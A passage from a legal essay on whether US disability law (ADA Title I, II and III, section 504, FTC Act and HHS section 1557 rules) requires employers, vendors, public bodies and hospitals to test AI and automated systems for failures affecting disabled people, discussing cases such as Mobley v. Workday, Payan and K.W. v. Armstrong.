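In July 2026 the Justice Department's guidance was still on its ADA website and still referred readers to the EEOC's May 2022 ADA document for more detail, but the EEOC has removed that document. Cullen's *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* reported on 27 January 2025 that the agency had taken down material on AI discrimination. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) connects the removals to the change of leadership at the EEOC and to President Trump's executive order on AI "dominance", and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) confirms that the ADA document was among them. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the document and the tips for workers both returned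 errors, while a landing page on AI and the ADA remained, with broken links and a video. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund hosts a copy of the ADA document.

The removal did not change anyone's legal duties. When the EEOC published the document, Paretti, Ray and Mrkonich told employers in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Americans with Disabilities Act Considerations* that it did not bind them. The statute, the regulations and the appendix remain in place. But rejected applicants have lost a plain official explanation to show employers, and enforcement is now less likely. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC has cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. This probably matters less for screen-out claims, which one person can bring without statistics.

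### Complaints since 2025

Several recent complaints allege discrimination under these provisions, but public reports show no agency or court ruling on whether any of the hiring tools discriminated.

On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which sells a video interview platform. They filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division under Colorado law, the ADA and Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act (Public Justice, *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology*, 2025). According to the National Law Review, the groups also filed with the EEOC. The complainant, a deaf and Indigenous employee of Intuit, had applied for a promotion. She alleges that parts of the interview had no subtitles and that Intuit refused her request for human captioning. After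 rejecting her, Intuit allegedly passed on automated feedback that advised her to "practice active listening".

If the account is accurate, the claims about missing subtitles and refused captioning are easier to prove, because they concern the accessibility of the interface and a request that Intuit knew about. The complainant would not need to show how the scoring worked. The complaint also alleges that the technology works worse for deaf applicants, and proving that would require comparing its results for deaf and hearing speakers.

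On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint centres on Emotify, a test in which applicants match faces to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism, so it may screen out qualified autistic applicants. It may also count as a medical examination, which an employer cannot legally require before making a job offer.

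The medical examination argument does not depend on the test being inaccurate. An employer using Emotify before an offer would be at greater legal risk if it identified autistic people perfectly. Criteria could cite the EEOC's 2022 document, which did not treat asking whether friends see you as optimistic as a disability-related inquiry, even though the answer may be related to depression. But the same document warned that such questions may still unlawfully screen out someone with major depression who could do the job, so it would not answer the ACLU's screen-out argument. Whether Emotify counts as a medical examination will probably depend on how closely it resembles the clinical tests. A trial with autistic volunteers would show whether they score lower, but it would not settle that question. One of the ACLU's lawyers said that vendors and employers have a legal obligation to "thoroughly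 vet" assessments. Title I does not expressly require this, so the statement is best read as a claim about what it takes to avoid liability.

Another dispute concerns layoffs, which Title I also covers. Curl's *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* reported in July 2026 that the plaintiffs blame AI tools that measured employees' activity. People on protected leave had less activity to measure, and the plaintiffs argue that the tools effectively penalised them with lower scores. An employer could check for this problem quite easily. It may not know who is disabled, but it knows who was on leave, and it can compare their scores with everyone else's before using the scores to make decisions.

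A separate lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, raises the question of the developer's own liability.

### What Title I requires before an employer uses a tool

Before using a hiring tool, an employer must make sure that it does not ask applicants about disabilities or amount to a medical examination, and must be ready to provide another format to an applicant who needs one. Title I does not require the employer to run trials with disabled people, measure error rates for each group or publish results. Failing to test does not violate Title I if the tool never disadvantages a qualified disabled person, but an employer can be liable to a single applicant even after careful testing.

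Employers can argue that the statute addresses this problem entirely through individual accommodation. The duty to accommodate covers only "known" limitations, and under the EEOC's appendix the disabled person must generally tell the employer that they need an accommodation. For tests, the appendix requires alternatives only "upon advance request", and an employer need not offer everyone a choice of format. The EEOC also observed there that accommodation often resolves disputes over selection criteria. Employers can add that disabilities vary too much for any trial to show that a tool works for everyone, whereas an accommodation can be fitted to the person who asks. On this view, Congress required clear notice and a quick alternative, and testing is advisable but not mandatory.

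This argument is strongest when the applicant knows about the barrier. Someone with severe arthritis knows that a timed keyboard test will be a problem, but someone with slurred speech may not know that software is scoring their voice. The word "known" appears in the accommodation paragraph but not in the screen-out paragraph, so an employer's ignorance is not in itself a defence to a screen-out claim. (b)(7) applies to selecting a test as well as administering it, and an employer selects its test before any applicant can request an accommodation. A claimant could argue that an employer cannot select a test "in the most effective manner to ensure" accuracy without some evidence of how it works for people with impaired speech. The EEOC's appendix weakens this reading, because it treats (b)(7) mainly as a rule about test formats.

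The appendix's section on contracts gives claimants better support. The EEOC wrote there that an employer holding a staff conference at a hotel has "a duty to ascertain and ensure" that the hotel is accessible. The employer could inspect the hotel itself or ask a local disability group to do so. A purchased hiring tool is similar in some ways, since the employer is choosing a supplier whose product its applicants will have to use. But the appendix also lets the employer require accessibility in the contract instead of inspecting the hotel, though the employer remains responsible to its staff if the hotel breaks that promise. An employer could do the same with a software vendor. The example is also about physical access, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to the accuracy of a score.

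## Can the company that built the system be held liable?

The ADA may not bind the company that built a failing AI system, because that company is often not an employer, a public body or a business open to the public. Yet it is usually the only party that can retrain the model. The most advanced attempt to hold a developer directly liable is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco against a company whose software many large employers use to sort job applications.

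### When a software vendor is an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggested to him that no person had read it. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on such tests.

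Workday argued that the discrimination statutes do not cover it because it is only a software vendor. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. On 12 July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) let the central claims proceed. The ADA defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, as do the federal statutes on race, sex and age discrimination. Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and that whoever performs it for them can be liable as their agent. The law firm Epstein Becker Green traces this reasoning to *Williams v. City of Montgomery*, a 1984 appeals court decision on agents to whom employers delegate such functions.

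Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human recruiter, and wrote that such a distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* But according to Midpage's case summary, she rejected two of Mobley's other arguments, holding that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not "procure" workers, and that Mobley had not plausibly alleged any intent to discriminate. That left disparate impact claims over race, age and disability. Lin let Mobley sue Workday on those claims without deciding whether its tools discriminate, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

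Her ruling does not reach every developer. Lin gave the example of a company that sells spreadsheet software, which an employer uses to filter applicants in a discriminatory way (Law and the Workplace, 2024). That company is not an agent, because it takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Seyfarth suggests that the degree of automation and decision-making authority mattered to her. On this reasoning, a company that scores video interviews is probably in Workday's position. The supplier of a general speech recogniser inside that product looks more like the spreadsheet company, even if its transcription errors caused the low score. A general chatbot that an employer asks to rank CVs, as Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do, is a harder case, because it recommends candidates but its developer never agreed to do hiring for anyone.

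The agency theory may also fail on appeal. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, refused to hold individual supervisors personally liable. It read "any agent" in the race and sex statute as making employers responsible for their staff. Workday could argue that the phrase likewise makes only the employer liable when the agent is a vendor. The best reply is that the Ninth Circuit was concerned about burdening individuals when Congress had exempted even small employers, and that this concern hardly applies to a company with more than 11,500 customers.

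### Cancer, asthma and gaps in a CV

Three more plaintiffs later joined Mobley. One of them, Jill Hughes, is a cancer survivor with asthma. On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled on another motion to dismiss. She let the age claims proceed but dismissed the claims under California law and Hughes's ADA claim, with permission to try again. HR Dive (2026) reports that Hughes's claim failed because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated on the basis of physical disability.

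In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing thought this was the only interesting issue in the ruling. A personality test might reveal depression, but Bussing doubted that screening tools would reveal cancer or asthma.

The plaintiffs responded on 27 March with an amended complaint alleging that Workday's tools use interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, all of which correlate with illnesses like Hughes's. Workday denies that its tools are trained to use or identify disability, but a gap in a CV can still act as a proxy for illness. This is also one of the easiest failures to test for, because a vendor could score the same CV with and without a year's gap and would not need to recruit disabled volunteers.

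### Why Workday's bias tests stayed secret

Workday already tests its products for bias, and the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* wanted the data, the testing code and the results. In May 2025, Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles the case's disputes over evidence, asked both sides for further briefs (Beeler, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers never filed theirs, according to a later order on Justia. They tried again in April 2026, and Beeler refused the request on 29 May.

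She accepted that the tests were relevant and, according to Favro in *AI Governance*, found that they had "probative value" even if they were not the best evidence. She refused because of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that the privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, a rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), and that code written by data scientists is engineering.

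Workday's in-house counsel had submitted a detailed declaration in reply. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, three points persuaded Beeler: Workday's lawyers had curated the test data, the purpose was legal advice, not business, and Workday had not sent the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, explains that Beeler drew on an earlier case that separated raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. The raw data is not privileged, but the choices can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

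The plaintiffs also pointed to an "AI Fact Sheet" in which Workday told the public that it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning outside the lawsuit that tests exist does not give up the privilege. The ruling would probably have been different if Workday had used the results in court to argue that its tools are fair.

The plaintiffs might still have been able to do their own analysis with the raw applicant records, but these belonged to Workday's customers, the employers. A party to a federal lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's standard contract leaves ownership of the records with the customer, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs therefore had to go to the employers, and some of those they subpoenaed told them to ask Workday.

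Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, the annual workforce data it files with the federal government, along with documents it had prepared as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, so these records bear on what it knew. But EEO-1 reports count employees by job category, race and sex, not disability, so they are little help to Hughes.

Houston Harbaugh reports that Lin upheld the order on 24 June 2026 and recommends it to defence lawyers as a "roadmap". The firm advises companies to have lawyers design the tests from the start, to keep them separate from any testing done for regulators, and never to rely on the conclusions in court unless they are willing to hand over the data. But the order is one discovery ruling on one set of facts, and other courts need not follow it.

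The ruling is a serious problem for a legal system that relies on lawsuits to make companies disclose their tests. Vendors can waive the privilege and show the court their tests when the results are good, and withhold them when the results are bad, so the disclosed results will be skewed in vendors' favor. In June 2026 a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the company "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Rejected applicants cannot check that statement against the results, and it is unclear from public accounts of the order whether the tests covered disability at all.

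The privilege helps by removing much of a cautious lawyer's reason for advising against testing. A vendor that finds its software marks down slurred speech can then fix the problem before it harms more applicants. But secrecy limits this benefit too. Workday let only people who needed the tests to give legal advice see them, and the engineers who would have to fix the software may not be among them.

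An express duty to report results would largely avoid the problem. Houston Harbaugh cites a 2011 decision that documents prepared for submission to the tax authorities were not privileged, and Beeler gave weight to Workday having submitted nothing. If a statute made a vendor file or publish its test results, as New York City makes employers publish summaries of bias audits, people could see those results without winning a discovery dispute, though the lawyers could still run a second, private test.

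### *Raines* and the direct liability of agents in California

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed Hughes's claim about proxies for illness when she ruled on the amended complaint on 22 June 2026. Workday had objected that Lin never gave permission for a new theory, but she held that the new allegations fell within the permission she had given. The proxy theory can go forward, but the ruling is weak evidence that it will succeed. Lin struck out another theory, that Workday is liable as an employer because it screens its own applicants with the same tools.

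She also kept the claims under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's employment discrimination statute. She held that it applies even to applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin rejected this argument, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision.

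Kristina Raines had a job offer as a food service aide, conditional on passing a medical screening. The employer had outsourced the screening to U.S. Healthworks, whose questionnaire asked about cancer, mental illness, HIV and many other things with no obvious bearing on the job. She declined to answer a question about her last menstrual period, and the employer withdrew the offer. She sued both the employer and U.S. Healthworks. The California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable if it has at least five employees and carries out, on the employer's behalf, activities that the statute regulates. The court observed that such a business is often in the best position to avoid the violation, and the same is true of an AI developer.

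*Raines* gives applicants a stronger basis for suing than the federal agency theory, because it was decided by the state's highest court and involved a company rather than a supervisor. Applicants can sue the vendor for its own conduct without showing that a particular employer is liable. The California claims in *Mobley* concern sex, race and age, but the statute also forbids disability discrimination and uses the same definition of an employer, so a disabled applicant could bring a similar claim. *Raines* probably does not help applicants sue a company that only supplies a component, because that company does not screen anyone for an employer.

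No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal her ruling on the age claims early to the Ninth Circuit, Law360 reported. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes, including one for disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's opposition of 10 November. Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions" at issue, that each customer enables and configures the features, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

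That last comparison is less damaging than it sounds. According to a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. The plaintiffs cite these figures, and Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) repeats them. Most applicants would be rejected or get no reply with or without the software, so a few declarations from rejected people could not show whether it made a difference. The full applicant records might, but employers still hold most of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame for the thin evidence, since Lin criticised them in January 2026 for being "asleep at the wheel". She will hear arguments on the classes on 9 March 2027.

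### Is an online AI product a "public accommodation"?

Many AI products are offered directly to the public and have nothing to do with hiring. Title III of the ADA forbids disability discrimination by anyone who owns, leases or operates a "place of public accommodation". The 1990 statute lists twelve categories of these places, such as restaurants, shops and hospitals, and does not mention websites. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a business needs a physical place to be covered.

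In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), a blind man could not order from the company's website and app with his screen reader. The Ninth Circuit held that Title III applied because the website and app connected customers to the goods and services of physical restaurants. But in *Gil v. Winn-Dixie* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a blind customer who could not refill prescriptions or link coupons on a supermarket's website. It held that a website is not itself a place of public accommodation, and that this one did not block access to the shops because customers could not buy anything on it and could do the same things in person. The court later vacated that decision because the case had become moot, so it is no longer binding.

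The First Circuit held in *Carparts* (1994) that public accommodations need not be physical structures. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit, held that deaf customers could sue Netflix over missing captions on its streaming service. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held in an unpublished 2015 decision that Title III did not cover Netflix because its services had no connection to a physical place. A chatbot company with no shops is in much the same position as Netflix, so Title III probably covers it in Massachusetts but probably not in California, where many AI developers have their headquarters.

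A developer that sells to other businesses is harder to hold liable. If an American clinic used a telephone system like Emma, *Robles* would support a claim against the clinic, because patients use the line to get care at a physical place. But the developer neither owns nor operates the clinic.

Even a developer that Title III covers might not have to improve its model. The Justice Department's regulations do not generally require a business to change its stock to include accessible goods, so a bookshop need not sell Braille books. A developer could argue that a voice assistant that better recognises dysarthric speech would be a different product from the one it sells for typical speech. A customer could answer that the developer sells a single service to everybody, and that Title III requires reasonable modifications unless they would fundamentally alter that service. The website cases do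 not settle this argument because they concern interface accessibility, such as whether a screen reader can read a button. A private plaintiff who wins under Title III can get an order to fix the problem and legal fees, but not damages.

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer whether or not it is an employer or a public accommodation. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and a company deceives customers if it makes a factual claim about its product without a reasonable basis.

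AccessiBe sold accessWidget, a plug-in that it said used AI to make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the final order of April 2025 bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG unless it has evidence. In effect, accessiBe must now test its products before making such claims, but a competitor that promises nothing about disabled users is under no such pressure.

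In May 2024 the ACLU asked the FTC to apply similar reasoning to hiring tests. Its complaint concerned three products from the consultancy Aon: a personality assessment, an AI video interview system, and a gamified cognitive ability test. Aon had marketed its assessments as "bias free". The ACLU called this deceptive, arguing that the personality assessment measures traits close to the characteristics of autism and mental health conditions, so it is likely to screen out people who could do the job. Aon responded that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines.

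The usual checks by race and sex would not support such a claim for autistic people. A vendor that wants to defend an advertisement with test results has to show them to the FTC, so it could not easily keep its tests secret the way Workday has kept its own. But applicants cannot bring this kind of case themselves, because the FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, and the agency does not have to respond to a complaint.

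### Contracts and indemnities

The employer is liable in any case for what a purchased tool does to its applicants, so it has reason to demand evidence from the vendor. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate for access to their own applicant and scoring data, for the results of any bias testing, and for terms on what the vendor must do if there is a lawsuit or a regulator investigates. The firm drew this advice from Beeler's order, which depended largely on who owned the data under Workday's contract. Before signing, an employer could also require error rates for applicants with dysarthria or a stutter.

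An indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover the employer's losses, would move the cost of a failure to the company that can prevent it, but courts may not enforce one. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the owner of apartment buildings that broke federal accessibility rules tried to recover its costs from the architect. The Fourth Circuit refused, reasoning that an owner who could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to comply. The Ninth Circuit, however, let a city pursue its contractor for a share of the costs of inaccessible bus facilities in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017). A developer whose model fails disabled users is in a similar position to an architect who designs an inaccessible building, so whether an indemnity holds up may depend on where the employer is sued.

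Contracts also favour customers with bargaining power. A company hiring thousands of people a year may get test results written into its contract, but a small firm will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Applicants have no say in these contracts and will normally never see them.

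## Must public services, health care and exams test their automated systems?

Public bodies and hospitals are legally responsible for an automated system that excludes disabled people, but no general federal rule requires them to test it first. Title II of the ADA covers state and local government, and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers anyone who receives federal money, so a public college or hospital can fall under both. A 2024 health regulation comes closest to a duty to look for failures. It requires hospitals and clinics to identify clinical tools that use disability as an input, but a tool can fail disabled patients badly even if it doesn't use that information.

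### Meaningful access

The basic test comes from *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federally funded body must give disabled people meaningful access to the benefit it offers. Tennessee had proposed to save money on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by paying for 14 days of hospital care a year instead of 20. Of the disabled Medicaid patients who used hospitals, 27.4% needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. Patients sued under section 504, and the Court unanimously ruled against them. It assumed, without deciding, that section 504 covers some cases of disparate impact, but found that disabled patients had meaningful access because they could use the 14 days as fully as anyone else.

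A gap between groups is therefore not enough to win a case. Suppose a state benefits agency replaces its telephone staff with a voice system that fails one caller in twenty overall, but three in four callers with slurred speech. Under *Choate*, a funded body may not define its benefit in a way that effectively denies disabled people access to it. This largely rules out the argument that the agency's benefit is a telephone line open to everyone. People ring the agency to claim money for food, so the benefit is the chance to make a claim.

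The Court also pointed out that Tennessee's limit did not sort patients by any "test, judgment, or trait" that disabled people are less able to meet. A speech recogniser does apply such a test, because callers must speak in a way the software can transcribe.

Smaller gaps are harder to judge. If the system usually understood slurred speech at the second attempt, the agency could argue that access was slower but still meaningful. The regulations the Court relied on require an equal opportunity to obtain the same result, not an identical result, and they set no acceptable error rate. If the system passed every caller it could not understand to staff within a minute, those callers would probably have meaningful access despite the poor speech recognition.

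*Choate* is also the main obstacle to reading a duty to test into section 504. Under the patients' interpretation, every funded body would have had to evaluate how each proposed action would affect disabled people. The Court found no sign that Congress wanted such "Handicapped Impact Statements", which it compared to the environmental studies that federal agencies must prepare. It added that a state would presumably have to break the analysis down by type of disability, because a change that hurts one group may hardly affect another. The Court counted this disaggregated evaluation as part of the burden.

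A claimant could reply that playing a few hundred recordings to a telephone system is much easier than forecasting the effects of every budget decision. That is a good answer to the Court's concern about burden, but a weaker one to its other point, that Congress had not asked for advance studies at all.

### What the Title II regulations require

The Justice Department's regulations under Title II are more specific. Section 35.130 contains two rules that could apply to software. According to *Public Entities*, by ILRU, a disability research centre in Texas, one rule bars a public body from using eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people, or tend to, unless it can show that the criteria are necessary for the service. An online identity check that requires claimants to turn their heads for the camera could break this rule, because some paralysed people cannot do so.

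The other rule bans "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, and it covers arrangements with contractors. It could apply to an agency's decision to route every call through a speech recogniser, even though the recogniser does not decide who is eligible. *General prohibitions against discrimination* (2026), an unofficial online guide to section 35.130, says the section covers policies with unintentional effects. Both rules apply for as long as the system is in use. But they prohibit discriminatory outcomes, so an agency that never checks its system still complies if the system happens to work for everyone.

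Section 35.160 requires a public body to take "appropriate steps to ensure" that it communicates as effectively with disabled people as with others. This suggests comparing the two groups, which an agency could hardly do without some figures. However, the section's detailed requirements concern aids for individuals, such as interpreters, and the body must give primary consideration to the aid that the person asks for. Section 35.161 requires automated telephone systems to work in real time for people who use text telephones or relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the two sides. A clinic that takes federal health funding has to meet the same standard. If it installed a system like Emma, the system would have to accept relay calls, but the regulation does not specify how well it must recognise slurred speech.

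Only section 35.105 expressly requires an evaluation. It gave every public body one year from January 1992 to examine its services, policies and practices, along with their effects, and to correct any that broke the rules. Public bodies had to invite comments from disabled people and their organisations. Those with 50 or more employees had to keep a public record for three years of the areas they had examined, the problems they had found and the changes they had made. The evaluation would be a reasonable template for checking an AI system, but the regulation sets no date for repeating it. Section 35.105 therefore doesn't require a city that buys a chatbot in 2026 to do another evaluation, though the other Title II rules give it a reason to.

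### Inaccessible software at a Los Angeles college

Los Angeles City College had a continuing duty to check its software because its own policy required it. Roy Payan and Portia Mason, who are blind, enrolled there in 2015 and used screen readers, which read text on a computer aloud. Payan's mathematics homework was in MyMathLab, a program that did not work with screen readers, so he had to do it with a tutor, in no more than two one-hour sessions a week. His classmates could do it whenever they liked. Mason could not finish a psychology paper because her professor required a research database that she could not use.

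In *Payan v. Los Angeles Cmty. College Dist.* (2021), blind students sued under Title II and section 504. The college's policy told staff to evaluate teaching materials for accessibility in advance. The library was supposed to test databases before acquiring them, but tested them only after a blind student reported a problem. The Ninth Circuit held that this could support a disparate impact claim, because choosing products from outside suppliers and checking them only after complaints was a neutral practice that created barriers for all blind students. The court still ordered a new trial because the trial judge had made the students present all their claims as disparate impact, including some about accommodations the college had promised them personally.

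This comes close to treating a failure to test as discrimination, but the students had also run into inaccessible products and had evidence that the college had ignored a policy.

At the second trial, the jury found the college district liable on 14 of 19 allegations, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Payan v. LACCD* (2026). It found nine of the violations intentional, including those involving the classroom software. By then the district had stopped using MyMathLab and adopted a new procedure for buying software. The judge ordered periodic independent assessments of the software's accessibility but refused the students' requests for expert monitoring and regular reports. The appeal court upheld that order in a companion ruling, *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2026), so the assessments must continue, but students have no guarantee of seeing the results.

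All of this concerned interface accessibility, and nobody argued that MyMathLab marked blind students' answers wrongly. The reasoning should still extend to model performance. A college that grades spoken French with a speech recogniser also applies one neutral practice to everyone, and a student who stutters may get a lower mark for the same answer. The student would have to show that this denied meaningful access to the course, and the *Payan* rulings set no threshold for how large the error must be.

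The claim might fail entirely in other parts of the country. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that section 504 does not cover disparate impact. Judge Kenneth Lee took the same view in his dissent from the 2021 *Payan* ruling. He argued that a college that picks a portal incompatible with screen readers has not discriminated "solely by reason of" disability, the phrase in section 504. The majority answered that Congress passed these laws mainly to address neglect, which is rarely deliberate. The Supreme Court agreed in 2021 to hear a case on the question, but the parties withdrew it.

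### Idaho's Medicaid formula

The clearest demand by a court for accuracy testing comes from Idaho, and it did not depend on disability discrimination law. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded what help each person needed, and software converted the answers into an annual budget. One woman's calculation began with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and continued through other needs. After the state cut some people's budgets in 2011, participants sued. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, officials called the formula a trade secret until an injunction made them disclose it.

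Disclosure allowed the plaintiffs to learn how the state had built the tool. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the state started with 3,512 participant records and used 733, about a fifth. It had thrown out some 1,300 as plainly wrong, and many of the rest had missing data or identity numbers that matched nobody. One record listed a budget of $24 million. One region had too few records in the final sample. The state argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula, but the judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

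Idaho's staff estimated that the tool would give between 10% and 15% of participants too little money, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The state defended the tool by showing that the average participant spent less than their budget. The judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics", and disabled users can make the same objection to a good overall error rate. Idaho had once let staff reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. That should have prompted the state to investigate, although it does not mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong, because people with the worst errors were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

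The state had not investigated. It knew that it needed to recalculate the formula every year but did not, and it had never counted how many people received too little. A manager testified that staff had always intended to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers had advised them to stop during the lawsuit. Because of that advice, Idaho had no test results, unlike in the Workday case, where legal privilege kept the results secret.

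The judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated their constitutional right to due process. He told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly for accuracy. The ACLU of Idaho's *Questions and Answers about the Idaho adult DD class action lawsuit* gives the deadline as 90 days. The state also had to plan how to help people appeal, since many had no guardian or relative to do it for them.

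In *K.W.*, the court faulted the state for not testing how well its model performed. The ruling is narrow because it rests on due process, which protects people when government takes away something the law entitles them to, such as Medicaid benefits. That would cover software that sets hours of home care, but not a private company's hiring tool, and probably not a public telephone line that merely frustrates callers. The ruling also did not depend on comparing disabled people with anyone else, because everyone in the class had a disability. An agency could break the same rule with a formula equally unreliable for everybody.

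### The health rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The federal health department, HHS, added a rule on clinical tools in 2024. According to the National Law Review, the department had become concerned about tools that states planned to use to ration care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The rule is section 92.210 of *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), published in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It covers hospitals, clinics, doctors' practices and health insurers that receive funds from HHS, as well as state Medicaid programmes and the department itself. A "patient care decision support tool" is anything a covered body uses to support clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart. Paragraph (a) has banned discrimination through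 such tools since 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, paragraph (b) has imposed an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Under paragraph (c), the body must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified.

This is a continuing duty to look, and it binds the deployer, not the developer. But it covers only tools that use disability as an input, and a tool can fail disabled patients more often without doing so. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will benefit from rehabilitation, and one input is whether the patient has a spinal cord injury. The hospital has to identify that model and consider whether it wrongly steers people with spinal injuries away from treatment. Now suppose the same hospital uses a speech recogniser to write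 up consultations, and doctors rely on the notes. Researchers found that Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, but a speech recogniser does not take aphasia as an input. Paragraph (b) therefore does not require the hospital to identify the recogniser, however badly it performs.

Some inputs are harder to classify. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to measure consciousness, gives points for speech, so a fully alert person who cannot speak because of cerebral palsy gets a lower score. The rule does not define "measure", so a patient could argue that the scale measures disability, while a hospital would probably say that it measures consciousness. The patients most at risk from such a tool are those whose disability affects the score without being named as an input.

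Paragraph (a) still applies to tools that paragraph (b) does not cover. A patient harmed by a sentence that the recogniser invented in her notes could complain that the hospital discriminated by using the recogniser, if the notes supported clinical decisions. A telephone line that only books appointments would fall outside section 92.210, but one that also decides who should go to an emergency department is probably covered.

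A large hospital would have to do more than a village clinic to make "reasonable efforts", but neither has to test its tools on disabled patients. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider a body's size and resources, whether the body used the tool as the developer intended, and whether the developer had warned it about possible discrimination. HHS would also consider whether the body had a process for evaluating its tools, which could mean asking developers for information, reading medical journals or analysing complaints.

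Section 92.210 was still in the official text in mid-July 2026. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations on gender identity, and the following June HHS (2026) told covered bodies that the other provisions remained in force. But *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a new rule that removes disparate impact from the department's enforcement of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, so the change does not settle how HHS will treat disability, but it suggests that the department will be less interested in complaints based only on unequal results.

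### Exams and automated proctoring

The ADA has a stricter accuracy standard for exams that control entry to education and the professions, such as university admissions tests and bar exams. Under section 36.309 of the Justice Department's regulations, a private exam board must choose and run an exam so as to "best ensure" that the results reflect what the exam is meant to measure rather than a test-taker's impairment. Title I has a similar rule for employment tests.

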